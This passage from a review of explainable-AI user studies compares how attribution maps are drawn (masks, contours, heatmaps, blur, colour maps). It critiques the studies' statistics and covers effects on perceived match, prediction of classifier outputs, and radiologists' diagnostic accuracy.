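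However, the score also depends on how much the nine versions differ. In an invented example, a map has the value 1 at the centre of a circle and falls evenly to 0 at the edge. The object is a disc with the same centre, half as wide as the circle, so a mask fits it exactly at a threshold of 0.5. If a viewer approves any mask with an overlap of at least 0.5, only thresholds between 0.29 and 0.65 pass, or about three of nine evenly spaced ones. A viewer of heatmaps could approve more versions because the bright centre stays in place while the limits change. The steeper slopes may therefore mean that heatmaps and contours remain acceptable over a wider range of settings. They don't show that people would accept a typical heatmap more readily than a well-chosen mask.

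### Settings that make a poor map fit

Participants approved an average of 3.59 of 9 versions when the map overestimated the object and 2.41 when it underestimated it. For overestimating maps, the averages were 4.24 for contours, 3.90 for heatmaps and 2.63 for masks. Zhao and colleagues infer that people forgive extra highlighted area as long as the map covers the object. This tolerance could hide a fault in a classifier that relies on the leaf under a butterfly as well as the butterfly. An accurate map would then overestimate the butterfly, and many viewers would call it a match.

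A second analysis examined the settings people approved. For masks and contours, they favoured low settings when the map underestimated the object and higher ones when the map overestimated it, choosing whichever made the map fit. A developer who adjusts a threshold by eye can do the same, making a map that spreads far beyond the object look accurate.

For heatmaps, the lower limit affected approval most. Widening or narrowing the range around the same midpoint made little difference, so drawing the full range of values worked about as well as clipping both ends. This result may not hold for pixel-level maps, because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and seldom have isolated outliers like pixel A.

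People also approved more versions of maps that were nearly binary, with most values close to one of two levels. Zhao and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a few values dominate and high when the values are spread out. The overall effect of entropy on the number of approvals was uncertain (−0.48 ± 0.80) but was strongest for overestimating maps. In the analysis of individual settings, high entropy clearly reduced approval of masks and contours.

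The likely reason, which Zhao and colleagues also give, is that the nine versions of a nearly binary map look alike. If a map contains only zeros and ones, every threshold between them produces the same mask, so a viewer who approves one has to approve all nine. This result may therefore reflect the test's design more than what people find convincing. Entropy had no significant interaction with the type of rendering.

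In a questionnaire after the trials, participants rated mental effort at 5.6 for contours and 4.97 for heatmaps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that contours take more effort, but each rating has a margin of ±0.47, so the two ranges overlap.

The experiment measured only whether the map seemed to match the object. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a map that matches a beagle even though the model predicts "grass". A viewer who judged by the match would wrongly expect the model to predict "beagle".

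### Jet overlays and blurred surroundings

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested whether people could predict a classifier's output. They compared jet overlays with photographs that had the unimportant areas blurred. They gave three reasons for trying blur: jet's colours can interfere with the photograph's, unimportant regions remain visible under jet and can attract attention, and blur is more natural because human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze.

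To compute the maps, they multiplied each photograph by 1,000 random masks $m_i$ and recorded the probability $p_i$ that ResNet-50, an image classifier, gave the class each time. The attribution map is the weighted average of the masks:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, m_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The jet version had an opacity of 0.4. In the blurred version, each pixel became the average of a square around it. For a map value $z$, the width of the square in pixels is

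$$w(z) = \left\lceil \frac{30}{1 + e^{20z - 10}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives the following widths:

| Map value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the square | 30 | 30 | 27 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A blur width of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged. The blur therefore works almost like a mask with a soft edge, and a viewer can't see any difference between 0.75 and 1, which the jet colormap shows in different colours.

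Yang and colleagues told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Each trial showed a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and the participant guessed which one the robot would choose. Participants received no feedback. The robot was right in 50 of the 150 trials and wrong in the other 100, where the two options were the true category and the robot's answer.

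The conditions combined three variables:

- The categories had real names, or were called "Category A" and "Category B".
- Participants saw no example images, randomly helpful ones, or ones chosen to be helpful.
- The images had no maps, jet maps or blur maps.

Of the resulting 18 combinations, Yang and colleagues left out the three with generic names and no examples, where participants could only have guessed, leaving 15. The analysis included 631 people recruited online, of whom 203 saw blur maps, 209 saw jet maps and 219 saw no maps.

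They found no significant difference between blur and jet, and combined the two in their main analysis. A supplement reports the results separately. Converted from its regression coefficients, the maps changed the odds that a participant would choose the true category as follows:

| Rendering | When the robot was right | When the robot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | × 0.61 | × 0.65 |
| Jet | × 0.54 | × 0.65 |

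When the robot was wrong, choosing the true category counted as a failed prediction, so the maps improved predictions of its errors, but they made predictions worse when it was right. On this scale, the maps reduced people's trust in the robot at least as much when it was right as when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues say that the maps encouraged people to consider that the robot might be mistaken. These figures don't show that the maps helped people tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

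Greater doubt improved the overall score because two-thirds of the trials were errors. Compared with people who saw only the photograph and the category names, those who also saw maps and helpful examples predicted the robot's answer more often:

| | Photograph and names only | With maps and helpful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Robot wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All trials | 49.8% | 55.0% |

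If the same rates applied to a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the score would fall from about 80% to 75%. The explanations would help overall only if the classifier was right less than about 64% of the time.

The experiment doesn't prove that blur and jet are equivalent. When the robot was right, their coefficients differed by 0.13, or roughly 1.6 standard errors with groups of similar size, so blur may have a modest advantage. The layout may also have reduced any difference, because the unaltered photograph appeared directly above each map and participants who found jet's colours distracting could look at it instead.

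### Colour maps and visual impairment

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, compared three colour maps as part of testing CUE, their model of how people understand explanations. The colour maps were blue-white-red, Coolwarm (a softer scale from blue to red) and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

They recruited 455 people online, of whom 78 reported a visual impairment, including 55 with colour blindness. Each person saw heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME, in all three colour maps, for 16 images. For each image, they judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct and rated their confidence, their mental effort and how efficiently they could answer.

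On average, participants judged 51.4% of the predictions correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although their average confidence was 73%. They gave the positive answer in 70% of the cases where it was right and 67% of those where it was wrong, so the heatmaps hardly helped them distinguish the two. A better colour map can't improve accuracy much if the heatmap lacks the information the task requires, so the finding that colour maps didn't affect accuracy is weak evidence. The published tests also compare impaired with unimpaired viewers within each colour map, not the colour maps with one another.

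Viewers with impairments were about as accurate as the others but reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency. The table shows the gaps as rank-biserial correlations, which are 0 if the groups don't differ and 1 if every unimpaired viewer has a better rating than every impaired one:

| Colour map | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
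| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

A gap of 0.52 means that, leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen unimpaired viewer has a better rating than a randomly chosen impaired viewer about 76% of the time. Labarta and colleagues conclude that Cividis did not close the gaps and made some of them larger than they were with blue-white-red.

The reported p-values cast doubt on that comparison. If the two groups don't differ, the standard error of the correlation is

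$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{3\, n_1 n_2}}$$

With 377 unimpaired and 78 impaired viewers, the standard error is 0.072. The efficiency gap for blue-white-red is then 3.5 standard errors, which matches the reported p-value of 0.0004. But the gap for Cividis would be 7.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value far below one in a billion, and the paper reports 0.0003. The reported value would fit a total of about 110 viewers. The p-values for Coolwarm have the same problem.

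If the groups for Cividis were that small, its efficiency gap would differ from the gap for blue-white-red by less than two standard errors, so chance could explain the difference. Labarta and colleagues also didn't test whether the gaps differed from each other.

Cividis is also sequential, while the other two are diverging, so on a signed LRP map it has no neutral colour to mark zero. A fairer test of accessible colours would compare only diverging colour maps. It would also separate participants with colour blindness from those with low vision, whom Labarta and colleagues combined in one group.

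### Clinical displays of the same output

In medicine, the most direct comparison of drawings comes from Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*. They used a commercial program that finds abnormalities in chest X-rays and gives each a confidence score. It could draw its findings in three ways:

- A closed line around the abnormality, with the score printed beside it.
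- A heatmap over the abnormality, from blue for low confidence to red for high.
- Both together.

Five trainee radiologists read X-rays from 249 emergency patients three times, at least a month apart. Each X-ray appeared with a different display each time, in random order. An experienced radiologist had judged from CT scans of the same patients that 162 of the X-rays showed a significant abnormality.

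| | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Abnormalities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed line | 68.2% | 75.2% | 63.9% |
| Heatmap | 70.3% | 76.5% | 66.8% |
| Both | 71.5% | 77.0% | 67.5% |
| Program alone | 84.6% | 77.8% | 81.4% |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays on which the reader correctly identified at least one key abnormality. The combined display was significantly better than the line alone on all three measures, and readers found significantly more abnormalities with the heatmap than with the line. Specificity, the share of normal X-rays that readers called normal, was about 89% with every display.

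The differences are small. The combined display's gain in sensitivity over the line is about 27 of 810 readings. With a correction for comparing three pairs of displays, this gain (p = 0.007) and the gain in abnormalities found (p = 0.004) would still be significant, but the gain in accuracy (p = 0.037) and the heatmap's advantage over the line (p = 0.043) would not. The study had no session without the program, so it can't show how much any of the displays helped.

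The combined display also gives slightly more information than the heatmap because it includes the exact score. Hong and colleagues suggest that colour draws attention to the findings, while the line makes readers less likely to overlook low-confidence ones. The program alone was much more sensitive than readers with any display, so readers must have rejected many of its correct findings.

Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, compared conventional colours with a "semantic" scheme in maps for spinal fractures on X-rays. A doctor in an earlier study had prompted the comparison by objecting that conventional maps, which run from blue or green to red whatever the predicted class, don't show that class at a glance. All groups of doctors diagnosed more accurately with conventional colours, despite the intuitive appeal of the semantic scheme.

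They also compared maps from two layers of the network. Maps of lower-level features, which highlight smaller anatomical landmarks, led to more accurate diagnoses than maps of higher-level features, particularly among experienced doctors. Unlike the comparison of colours, this one changes the attributions themselves, so it is evidence about which map to compute rather than how to draw it.

### Clinical displays with more or less information

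Other clinical studies vary the information the display gives the doctor. In *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023), radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses on chest X-rays. An AI program gave its result as text alone, text with a confidence score, or text with a score and an overlay marking the location. Text alone significantly improved detection compared with no AI.

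The three displays contain different amounts of information, so the study can't show whether a different overlay would have worked better. Readers had only 25 seconds per case, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge may have limited the use of the more complex displays. They also report that readers did not perform best with the displays they preferred.

In the pilot study *Color Shadows (Part I)*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2022) gave seven doctors activation maps for spinal X-rays. The doctors' accuracy improved significantly with the maps, although they did not rate them as significantly useful. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few doctors and the set of images was small and carefully chosen. The study tested the doctors with and without maps, so it doesn't show how maps should be drawn.

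AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a larger contrast, between radiologists working unaided, with AI, and with AI plus an explanation. On cases the researchers had manipulated, adding the explanation reduced automation bias, the tendency to follow the AI uncritically, from 41.7% to 20.0% among the least experienced readers. On the other cases, accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with AI and the explanation. These figures are about whether readers had an explanation, and a different drawing could have had a larger or smaller effect.

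### Preference, match, prediction and diagnosis

These experiments measured different outcomes, and each outcome can improve for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding the model:

| Outcome | Where it was the measure | What could raise it without better understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The ophthalmologists' comparisons | A picture that agrees with the viewer's own reading |
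| Perceived match with an object | Zhao and colleagues | Settings that trim the map to the object |
| Prediction of the model's output | Yang and colleagues | General distrust, if the test contains many errors |
| Accuracy of the viewer's own diagnosis | Hong and colleagues, Famiglini and colleagues | A display that points to lesions, whatever the model relied on |

Preference is a poor guide to diagnostic accuracy. In the lung nodule study the two didn't correspond, and in the pilot study on spinal X-rays doctors improved with maps they didn't find significantly useful. Hong and colleagues found closer agreement. Three of their five readers preferred the combined display, which also had the highest accuracy. But those readers also rated it the most tiring, which could matter more over a full working day than in a test.

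Perceived match doesn't carry over to predicting the output either. When Yang and colleagues' participants saw no explanations, they mostly expected the robot to give the answer they thought correct. A drawing that makes a map seem to fit the object could strengthen that expectation, which would improve viewers' predictions when the model is right and worsen them when it is wrong. Neither study tested this, because Zhao and colleagues didn't ask for predictions and Yang and colleagues didn't ask whether the maps fitted.

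Predicting a model's answer and making a correct decision can require different responses. In Yang and colleagues' error trials, participants who chose the true category always mispredicted the model, but a doctor with the same X-ray would have to choose the true category. Recognising the model's error helps the doctor only if it leads to a better diagnosis, and distrusting a correct finding does harm.

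Results transfer more safely between studies that measure the same outcome on similar maps. Hong and colleagues' result is reasonable evidence about other programs that mark a few compact regions on X-rays, and Zhao and colleagues' result may extend to other smooth, coarse maps of single objects. Neither result is much evidence about scattered gradient maps. The MorphoSHAP study doesn't provide that evidence either, because its four masks came from different attribution methods.
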